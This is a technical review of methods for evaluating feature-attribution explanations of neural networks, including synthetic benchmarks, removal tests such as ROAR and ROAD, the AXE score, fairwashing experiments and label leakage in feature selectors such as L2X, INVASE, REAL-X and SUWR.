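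The table gives the mean squared error of two methods in four tests, so lower values are better. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of another feature. In the cancellation test, one feature can cancel another's effect. In the meaningful-zero test, a value of zero changes the output, as a heart rate of zero would.

| Test | Integrated Gradients, handcrafted | Integrated Gradients, trained | KernelSHAP, handcrafted | KernelSHAP, trained |
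|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Meaningful zero | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.301 |

In the meaningful-zero test, both methods explained the handcrafted network perfectly. They made errors on the trained networks, probably because those networks had not learned the formula accurately. If the benchmark had included only trained networks, these errors would have looked like failures of the methods.

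The package also revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. One test includes features that add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the prediction. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, should give these features zero importance, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied one of the method's steps at the point DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended.

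But even when the weights are known, there is more than one way to divide the credit among the features. Lee and colleagues define most of the correct scores as the change in output when they set a feature to zero, so the scores depend on a constant baseline. In the tests with paired features, the scores also depend on the order in which the features are set to zero. Suppose the weight of x is 1 when a switch c is 0 and 3 when c is 1. With x = 1 and c = 1, the output is 3.

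The interaction test sets x to zero first, which removes the whole output, so x gets a score of 3 and c gets 0. Setting c to zero first would give c 2 and x 1. Shapley values average the two orders and give 2 to x and 1 to c. The test counts this result as an error because its correct answer always gives the switch, c, a score of zero, although c is a control-flow feature of the kind that S1 to S3 require a selection to include. The cancellation test uses the opposite order. A non-zero error in these tests may therefore mean only that a method follows a different convention.

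Handcrafted networks may also be unlike the ones people want to explain. In the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients did worse on the handcrafted network than on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation drives gradients to zero in the handcrafted network, while a trained network spreads the calculation over many neurons. They accept that an explanation method's performance on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones.

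### Removing parts of a bird

In 2023, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published FunnyBirds, a dataset that lets researchers measure what a trained network uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe the method as having four steps.

1. Generate pictures of birds from interchangeable parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, so that the combination of parts determines which of 50 classes a bird belongs to.
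2. Train a network on complete birds and on birds with parts missing.
3. Remove part j from a test picture and fill the gap with the background that the part was covering.
4. Calculate the part's importance as g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j), where f is the network's output for the class.

A network might give a class a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.3 without the beak but stays at 0.9 without the tail, the beak scores 0.6 and the tail scores 0. The second step addresses the problem in the two-copies example. A bird without a beak is no longer a strange input, so the drop is more likely to measure the network's reliance on the beak.

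In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to three other kinds of data. For binary images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black. They dropped three classes that had differed from others only in colour, which left 47. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each successive point's distance from the silhouette's centre, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 steps. To remove a part, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again.

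The tabular data have three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if 0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2) exceeds 0.6. Here the researchers lowered a feature by one step instead of removing it, and used the change in the network's output as that feature's importance.

The networks varied in quality, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for the table. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this variation doesn't matter, because the measured importance describes whatever the network does, including its mistakes. They are right when the ground truth comes from the model, and this is a clear advantage over answers built into the data.

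They compared each method's map with the measured importance using a similarity score, which is 1 when the two distributions of importance are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
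| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (SHAP for time windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE (local decision rules) | – | – | 0.784 |

The table shows the better of T-SHAP's two variants. KernelSHAP probably scored near zero on time series because it treated every time step as a separate feature.

The results for silhouettes do not support a ranking of the methods. The gradient-based methods' scores had standard deviations of about 0.43, far larger than the gaps between methods. A second measure, which tests how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, nearly reversed the order, with LIME at 0.93 and the three gradient-based methods between 0.50 and 0.56. The framework also gives every pixel in a part the same importance, so it penalises a map that marks only the outline, even though only the outline distinguishes one wing from another in a silhouette.

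### Whether the measurements are free of artefacts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that their synthetic settings allow interventions without artefacts. It is plausible that the interventions avoid producing strange inputs, because the altered examples resemble training examples. But even when an altered input looks ordinary, the difference in output may not measure importance.

Removing one part at a time doesn't detect redundancy. Suppose either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species. The probability stays at 0.9 when one of them is missing and falls to 0.1 when both are. Each part then has a measured importance of zero, so a map that divides the importance between them is counted as wrong. Removing pairs of parts would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

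Redundancy also shows that "using a feature" can mean more than one thing. An explanation that marks only the beak gets the best possible score on sufficiency, which measures how well the marked features preserve the prediction on their own, and the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls without them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It argues that the choice of criterion depends on what the explanation claims about the model, and must be justified by the setting in which people use the explanation. A ground truth measured from the model is therefore specific to the criterion used to measure it.

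The tabular intervention measures the effect of a small step rather than the effect of removing part of the input. The step of 0.01 is so small that the change in output is nearly the gradient multiplied by 0.01. This probably explains why the gradient scored 0.98 while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare the input with a baseline of zero, scored about 0.64. The gap is weak evidence that the gradient is the more faithful method, because the test nearly compares the gradient with itself.

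The two questions can have very different answers. In the row x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 0.8, the sum in the label formula is 0.80, so the label is 1. Setting x1 to zero lowers the sum to 0.30 and changes the label, while setting either of the other features to zero leaves the sum above 0.6. But the sine curve is almost flat at x1 = 1, so one step down in x1 changes the sum by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for x2 and 0.0006 for x3. If a network's output rises smoothly with the sum, the framework would assign about 80% of the importance to x2 and 2% to x1.

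Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present the small step as a way to avoid choosing a baseline and keep every input valid. It does both, but only by measuring sensitivity to a slight change in a feature instead of the effect of losing that feature.

### When the two ground truths nearly coincide

Researchers who build the answer into the data can respond to the objection from equally good models by arguing that good data leave few ways to predict accurately. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, explains the reasoning in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. Ideally, a synthetic dataset allows only one valid reason for each label, so a model that predicts accurately must have learned that reason. The catalogue acknowledges that not all synthetic datasets meet this ideal. It also cites a recommendation to score explanations only where the prediction is correct and confident.

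High accuracy does not show that a model relies on the features the dataset's designer intended. Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, a convolutional network was right 93% of the time, but only about half of the importance in its maps fell on the shape. When every combination was equally common, the background was no longer a clue. Accuracy was lower, at 86%, but about 95% of the importance fell on the shape, as the designer intended.

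The argument applied less well to a vision transformer, a network that can combine distant parts of an image from its first layer. It was right on 82% of the balanced images, and the methods assigned only about 70% of the importance to the shape. The network may have used irrelevant background, or the methods may have explained the network badly. Comparing the results with the designer's answer cannot show which happened, and an accuracy of 82% is low enough that the first is possible.

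The suppressor example shows that the cue must be strictly exclusive. In that example, x1 is the only feature associated with the label, yet the perfectly accurate model uses x2. The argument works only if the irrelevant features are independent of the label and the relevant features taken together, so that they cannot help even indirectly. S1 to S3 meet this condition because their features are independent, and Switching Panels comes close.

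Under these conditions, a model near the best possible accuracy can rely only slightly on irrelevant features, so an explanation that assigns them most of the importance is wrong about both the data and the model. This argument is weaker for features that an explanation leaves out, because an accurate network may not use them either, as with x8.

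## Tests that need no known answer

Most people who rely on an explanation want to check it for a model trained on real data, where nobody wrote the formula behind the labels. Experts can't always supply the correct answer either. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a neural network that predicts diabetes from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Practitioners don't yet know which parts of the recording reveal the disease, so they can't mark them.

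Even a reliable expert would be describing which features matter in the disease, and the model may use different ones. A test that needs only the model and its data avoids both problems. Most such tests assume that hiding an important feature changes the prediction more than hiding an unimportant one, so their results depend on how the tester hides a feature.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test hides an image's pixels one at a time, from the highest score on the map to the lowest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under its probability curve. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly during deletion, which gives a small area, and rise quickly during insertion, which gives a large one.

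Suppose an image has four patches and the model gives the image's class a probability of 0.9. Hiding the patches in map A's order lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while map B's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Map A does better because its deletion area is 0.33, compared with 0.60 for map B. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

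The value that replaces the hidden pixels can determine which map scores best. Suppose a model outputs 2·x1 + x2 and an image has x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.9. If hidden pixels turn black (0), hiding x1 lowers the output by 1.2 and hiding x2 lowers it by 0.9, so the best map ranks x1 first. If they turn grey (0.5), the drops are 0.2 and 0.4, so the best map ranks x2 first. Integrated Gradients also needs a reference input. For this model, its scores equal the drops when that reference matches the test's fill value, so it does best with a matching reference. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that deletion is also sensitive to the fill value in deep networks, where the effect is harder to predict.

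Some researchers now produce maps by optimising these areas directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to output rankings that do well on deletion and insertion, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also targets both areas. We should expect such maps to score highly, and their scores are evidence of a faithful explanation only if the areas measure faithfulness.

### Prediction gaps

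For tabular data, a common alternative is to add random noise to some features and measure how much the prediction changes. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change when the noise affects the k highest-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same quantity for low-ranked features. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, includes both and reports the area under the curve over all values of k, so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice of k.

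PGI also depends on the amount of noise, which Rawal and colleagues illustrate with a model that outputs 1 if x1 is positive and ignores x2. For an input with x1 = 2 and x2 = 2, a correct explanation ranks x1 first. Noise in x2 never changes the output, so an explanation that ranks x2 first has a PGI of 0. Noise in x1 changes the output only if it pushes x1 below zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens in fewer than 1 in 30,000 draws, so the correct explanation will almost certainly have a PGI of 0 too. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens in 16% of draws, but many of those draws are unlike any real row. Rawal and colleagues point out that choosing the right amount of noise requires knowing in advance what the explanation should be.

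PGI uses only the order of the features. Infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare, also uses the size of their scores. If a map gives x1 a score of 0.3 per unit and the tester lowers x1 by 2, the map implies that the output will fall by 0.6. If the output falls by 0.4, the squared error is 0.04, and infidelity is the average of such errors over many random changes. Infidelity can also reverse a ranking given by sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

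Rawal and colleagues argue that choosing the changes for a score of this type also determines which method scores best, because one can calculate the map with the smallest error. If the changes are normally distributed noise, that map is essentially LIME's, and as the noise shrinks, it approaches the gradient. If the changes replace features with their averages, with suitable weights, the map is SHAP's. They extend the argument to PGI, but it fits less well there because PGI doesn't compare a map's numbers with the change in output.

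### Why a drop in accuracy is ambiguous

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses from the hiding itself. Their network, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on images with 90% of the pixels replaced, it reached 63.53%.

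Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there. The original network failed because it had never seen images like these. If hiding random pixels can lower accuracy so much, a drop after hiding a map's top pixels does not show that those pixels mattered.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found that completely random explanations sometimes got better plain removal scores than ones that matched a known answer. Insertion has the same weakness because it starts from a blank image, which is also unlike the training data. *Back to the Baseline* argues that the insertion test therefore favours maps that make the image look normal again in as few steps as possible. Filling the gaps with plausible content generated by a model did not solve the problem either.

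### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to resolve the ambiguity by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from images altered in the same way, low accuracy should mean the removed pixels carried information.

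They applied ROAR to 18 variants of explanation methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They also ran a version that kept the top pixels instead. The two versions together required 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified gradient) all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. Averaging 15 noisy versions of a map, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. But squaring the noisy maps before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared), or taking their variance (VarGrad), did far better than the random ranking.

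However, retraining changes what the test measures, because the map explains the original network while the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. In the example with two copies of a feature, a correct explanation of the model that uses only x2 would do badly under ROAR, since a retrained network could switch to x1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and test several levels of removal partly for that reason.

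Hooker and colleagues' own validation experiment also shows the difference. They generated data in which four of 16 features carried the signal, then removed the features in the worst possible order, with those four last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until 75% of the features were gone. They took this as evidence that ROAR is the better test. But their formula adds a shared disturbance to all 16 features, so the other 12 are suppressor variables that the original model uses, and at least part of the early drop was real. ROAR correctly identified where the information was but did not detect the original model's reliance on the suppressors.

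Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove a related result in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They use two independent coin flips, x1 and x2, where the label is x1. Suppose some models rely on x1 and others on x2. A method that correctly marks whichever one the model uses will sometimes mark x2, and removing x2 doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy. A method that always marks x1, even when the model uses x2, therefore scores better.

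### ROAD: fill in and skip the retraining

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) examined why removal tests contradict one another. They tested eight methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a constant fill value, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked best of the four Integrated Gradients variants in one order and worst in the other. The researchers traced much of the inconsistency to the shape of the filled area, which reveals the class. A network given only the locations of the removed pixels was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

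Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the filled area harder to recognise. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to spot pixels that are exact averages. This is a simple form of conditional imputation with one draw, because the new value depends on the visible pixels.

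The table shows the rank correlation between the orders in which different versions of the test placed the eight methods.

| Versions compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

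Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it barely changed the ranking once the fill was less conspicuous. Testing one method then took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. The higher correlations between versions of the test mean that the ranking depends less on arbitrary settings, but the versions could still share a fault.

### What later evaluations found

In a study revised in 2026, Song and colleagues identified such a fault. They blurred maps before testing them, using a standard smoothing filter or giving each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. Neither step uses the model or the image, so neither can add information about what the model does. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 to 76 of 81 combinations of dataset, map and removal level, and the ROAD result in 76 to 78.

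A network retrained on photographs of 200 bird species was 71% accurate when half the pixels had been removed at random, and 28% accurate when the removed half was a single random rectangle. The probable reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a solid block destroys more of it than removing scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' success may come from the shape of their maps.

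Zheng and colleagues tested the scores themselves by corrupting an explanation method's maps with increasing amounts of randomness, which gave them a known order from best to worst. Their own score, F-Fidelity, first fine-tunes the network on inputs with random parts missing, then never hides a larger share of an input than was missing during fine-tuning. EVAL-X similarly uses a predictor trained on random masks. F-Fidelity recovered the known order better than earlier scores on images, time series and text. They tested only random corruption, so the results don't show whether blurring would also raise F-Fidelity scores.

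Decision trees offer another check, because anyone can read the rules they follow. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) used removal scores to rate perfect explanations of such trees, on datasets of 52,000 images. Even the best score was 30% away from the value a perfect explanation should get, and the study concludes that current scores are not reliable enough for real use. In their 2026 review of earlier work, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that four evaluations of such scores all found many widely used ones unreliable and unstable across settings.

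A more direct measure is diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a score rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Choosing at random would give 50%. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the measure to explanations that language models give in words, using edited models to establish which explanation is faithful.

### AXE: predicting the output from the top features

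Rawal and colleagues proposed a test in 2025 that neither hides features nor uses a known answer. AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) rests on three principles:

- Local contextualisation: the explanation that scores best should be able to differ from one row to the next.
- Model relativism: it should be able to differ from one model to another.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

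For each row, AXE takes the n features with the largest absolute scores and finds the k rows of the dataset that are closest in those features. It then predicts the model's output for the row from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The AXE score is the share of rows for which the prediction is right. In the example where the model uses only the sign of x1, rows with a similar x1 nearly all have the same output, so an explanation that marks x1 scores about 1. Rows with a similar x2 have mixed outputs, so an explanation that marks x2 scores about 0.5.

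Rawal and colleagues also applied AXE to the patient whose BMI score was negative under SHAP and positive under Integrated Gradients. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. These numbers appear to be shares of the five neighbours, in which case SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour. The result can't show whether BMI's score should be negative or positive, because AXE ignores the signs of the scores.

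PGI and PGU fail only the third of these principles, because they depend on synthetic inputs. Comparisons with a known answer pass the third but fail the other two. Rawal and colleagues' main example is using a linear model's coefficients as the correct answer for every row. If the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, any map with two positive scores and the larger one on x1 gets full marks. The same map would get full marks if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, although x2 would then hardly matter.

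This objection is fair for a fixed list of coefficients, but it doesn't apply to known answers in general. The correct features in S1 to S3 change from row to row, and FunnyBirds derives its answer from the particular model and image. AXE is also insensitive to the sizes of the scores, because it uses them only to choose the top features.

### Explanations that hide a protected attribute

The main experiment concerns fairwashing, which means producing explanations that conceal discrimination. Rawal and colleagues used a 2019 attack that exploits the synthetic inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. The attacker builds a model that decides real cases by a protected attribute, such as race or gender, but uses a harmless decoy feature when an input looks synthetic. LIME or SHAP then ranks the decoy as the most important feature.

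The researchers built ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime. For each model, they compared correct explanations, which put the protected attribute first, with explanations that put a decoy first. The correct explanations were rated better by AXE for all ten models, by PGI for seven and by PGU for three. For a credit model designed to fool LIME, PGI was 0.032 for the protected attribute and 0.148 for the decoy, while AXE was 1.00 and 0.68.

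The result is strong evidence against relying on PGI or PGU when someone may have manipulated the model. It is weaker evidence for AXE, because these models used only one feature on real cases. That feature was bound to predict their outputs almost perfectly, and no decoy had an AXE score above 0.77. The experiment included no model that combined several features and no decoy that closely tracked the protected attribute.

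### Whether a predictive feature is a used feature

A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose a model outputs 1 when BMI is above average and ignores glucose, which has a correlation of 0.6 with BMI. With plenty of normally distributed data, neighbours chosen by glucose would predict the output correctly about 70% of the time, so an explanation that marks glucose as important would score well above the 50% for an irrelevant feature. AXE would still score the correct explanation higher, because BMI would score 100%.

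The test can favor the wrong explanation when a model combines features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x1 + x2 is positive, where x1 and x2 are independent and standard normal. The table also has a column x3 that the model does not use, equal to x1 + x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. This column might be a risk score that a clinic calculated from the same measurements. With plenty of data, x1 or x2 alone predicts the output correctly 75% of the time, while x3 does so 89% of the time. An explanation that ranks the unused x3 first therefore wins when n = 1.

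Using more features does not reliably correct this. The order x1, x2, x3 scores 75%, 100% and 100% for n = 1, 2 and 3, an average of 92%. The order x3, x1, x2 scores 89%, 90% and 100%, an average of 93%. PGI would get this case right at k = 1, because noise in x3 never changes the output.

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE around user studies in which good explanations helped people predict what a model would do, and x3 does help with that. But AXE could mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a protected attribute, because it might favour an explanation that marks a column as important when the model ignores it.

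*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses AXE to distinguish models that are about equally accurate. This can work only where the models' predictions differ on real rows. In the example with two copies of a feature, the models agree on every real row, so any given explanation has the same AXE score for all of them. The on-manifold principle excludes the altered inputs that would distinguish them.

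## How a selection can give away the label

Rong and colleagues found that the locations of removed pixels can reveal an image's class, although nobody had designed the maps to do so. But when researchers train a selector and a predictor together, as in L2X and INVASE, the training favours selections that reveal the class.

The selector receives the whole input, but the predictor receives only the selected values, with a constant in place of each hidden one. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions as accurate as possible, usually with a penalty for each feature kept. Real values rarely equal the constant, so the predictor can detect which features are missing and use that pattern as evidence about the label. Replacing the constant with random draws makes the pattern harder to detect, which is one argument for multiple imputation.

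*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example. A selector examines all of a patient's data. If pneumonia is more likely than a cold, it keeps only the patient's height, and otherwise it keeps only hair colour. A predictor trained with this selector can answer "pneumonia" whenever it receives a height, whatever the height is. It will be as accurate as a predictor that uses all the data, but the explanation wrongly suggests that height is evidence of pneumonia. This failure is called encoding, or leakage.

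### One selected feature can be enough

Jethani and colleagues proved in 2021 that encoding can reduce a selection to at most one feature per input. Their first lemma shows this for the best possible result of joint training when D features completely determine a label with K classes, K is no larger than D, and every selected feature adds to the penalty.

The proof works by counting masks. With D features, there are D different masks that keep exactly one feature, so the selector can assign a different mask to each class. For handwritten digits, it could keep the first pixel for every 0, the second for every 1, and so on. The predictor then only has to learn which mask goes with which digit. This already gives perfect accuracy, so selecting more pixels would only increase the penalty.

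When the label is partly random, the selector needs a different mask for each probability instead of one for each class. This is fairly easy, because an image of 784 pixels has 307,721 masks that keep at most two pixels, enough to encode the probability of a yes-or-no label to five decimal places.

### Why control-flow features disappear

The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues concerns labels that come from a decision tree with a different set of features at the end of each branch. In S1, the sign of x11 determines whether the label depends on x1 and x2 or on x3 to x6. Suppose one selector keeps x11 and the features in each row's formula, while another keeps only the formula's features. The second selector's predictor can still apply the right formula, because the selected features, either x1 and x2 or x3 to x6, identify it. Both predictors can be equally accurate, but omitting x11 avoids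 the penalty for selecting it, so training favours the second selector.

The proof compares only these two selectors. By the counting argument above, a selector could keep even fewer features by conveying the label's probability through the mask and dropping other relevant features too. The lemma therefore gives a reason to expect x11 to be missing, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the selection will be right.

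*Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the problem to "switch features", which affect the label through how they divide up the possible inputs. It shows that L2X and INVASE can still leak information in this setting. Both methods train on a loss that is meant to approximate another, but different features minimise the two losses.

### What the trained selectors kept

Jethani and colleagues compared L2X and INVASE with their own method, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks instead of the selector's masks. They also built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly, so the optimisation procedure cannot explain any advantage REAL-X has over BASE-X. The table shows how often each method selected x11, which is relevant in every row of the data.

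| Dataset | REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 100% | 35.0% | 41.1% | 24.3% |
| S2 | 100% | 24.5% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| S3 | 100% | 27.2% | 37.6% | 61.5% |

The second lemma predicts a rate of 0% for the three jointly trained methods. The researchers attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete optimisation. L2X had to keep four or five features, so it sometimes had room to include x11 without penalty.

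INVASE predicted 71.3% of rows in S1 correctly, close to the limit of about 73%, although it left out x11 in most of them. The researchers then scored the same selections with EVAL-X, a separate predictor that was trained on random masks and so could not adapt to INVASE's choices. Accuracy fell to 66.8% for INVASE, but only from 70.1% to 68.6% for REAL-X. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features, with a false discovery rate of 10.7% on S1 compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

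Because the datasets have only 11 features, the researchers could check EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of features. EVAL-X's AUROC values were up to 0.027 too low on S1 and up to 0.005 too low on S2 and S3. REAL-X ranked first whether EVAL-X or the separate models did the scoring, but L2X and INVASE swapped ranks on S1, so very small differences in EVAL-X scores do not reliably show which method is better.

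The drop was much larger on MNIST. A predictor given the whole image was right 97.8% of the time, and for each method the researchers chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of that figure.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X selected a single pixel. Its accuracy of 11.4% is about the same as answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, for every image. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7, so its predictor could recognise those digits by how few pixels were selected. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which the researchers attribute to poor optimisation.

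EVAL-X was trained on masks that hide about half the pixels, so its accuracy on much smaller selections may be too low. This could explain part of the drop for INVASE and BASE-X. It hardly matters for L2X, because no predictor could reliably identify a digit from the value of one pixel.

The third test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, little better than guessing. Two radiologists then viewed the selections for 50 X-rays in random order and ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X suggests that joint training made the selections less useful to doctors.

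### A condition for selections that do not leak

EVAL-X can expose encoding after the fact. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set out what a selector must do to avoid it. They distinguish two kinds of leakage:

- Label leakage occurs when knowing which features the selector chose changes the probability of the label, even though one already knows their values.
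- Feature leakage occurs when that knowledge changes the probabilities of the hidden values.

They prove that a selector is free of both if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. So if two inputs have the same values for those features, the selector must make that selection equally often for both.

In their example, the label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows a selector that breaks the rule.

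| x1 | x2 | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each entry in the third column occurs with only one label, so the predictor can always be right. It receives 0.75 features on average, although calculating a sum requires both numbers. The first and third rows show the violation. Both have x1 = 1, but the selector keeps x1 alone only in the first, where x2 is also 1. The value x1 = 1 leaves labels 1 and 2 equally likely, but the predictor can tell that the label is 2 because x1 was selected alone.

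### Revealing features step by step

Oosterhuis and colleagues also propose a method that meets the condition, called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). It makes a selection as follows:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If the process continues, use the same values to choose one or more new features, and reveal them.
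4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process stops or reaches a maximum number of steps, and never hide a revealed feature again.

A feature that stays hidden to the end cannot have affected any decision, so the selection cannot leak its value. This is true only because the selector cannot hide a feature again after revealing it. Otherwise, the selector could look at x11, use it to choose the other features, and then hide it.

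Suppose the label is the product of x1 and x2 instead of their sum. SUWR could reveal x1 first and stop if it is 0, because the product must then be 0. If x1 is 1, it would also reveal x2. It would reveal 1.5 features on average and leak nothing. Predicting the sum perfectly always requires both features.

In S1, the natural order is to reveal x11 and then the features it makes relevant. SUWR learned this order and selected x11 in every row of all three benchmark datasets that contain a control-flow feature.

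SUWR makes its first choice before seeing any values, so that choice has to be the same for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that some blind selection is unavoidable. If every combination of feature values is possible and a leak-free selector may keep only one feature, it cannot adapt its choice to the input. They also conjecture that SUWR can represent every leak-free selector when all combinations are possible.

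One test of whether existing methods leak the label used ten binary features and a label equal to (x1·x2 + x3·x4 + … + x9·x10)². Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, it was possible to closely approximate the smallest error that a leak-free selector can achieve for any number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, which selects and predicts within one network, all had errors below this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features. SUWR's error did not fall below the limit.

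REAL-X's selector can give away the label even though its predictor learns from random masks, which carry no information about the label. The selector receives the whole input, so it can choose the features whose values lead the predictor to the right answer.

Leakage did not help on new data. With the formulas of S1 and separate training and test rows, SUWR had an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.792 for INVASE and 0.748 for REAL-X. A predictor given exactly the correct features reached 0.818. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that a selector that can leak has more ways to overfit. That is plausible, but tuning also strongly affects these comparisons. REAL-X had a false discovery rate of 41.9% here, about four times the rate that Jethani and colleagues reported for the same formulas.

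On FashionMNIST, SUWR identified one pair of trousers from two nine-pixel patches and one bag from four patches, one of which was empty. A person might not choose these patches, but the method guarantees that each prediction used nothing else.

### Encoding as conditional dependence

Puli and colleagues define encoding by what a selection reveals about the label. Take a selection v and the values a of the features it keeps. Let E_v be 1 if the selector chooses v for an input and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections and values that actually occur, the label still depends on E_v once a is known. For this to happen, the values must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose v, and learning that it did must change the probability of the label.

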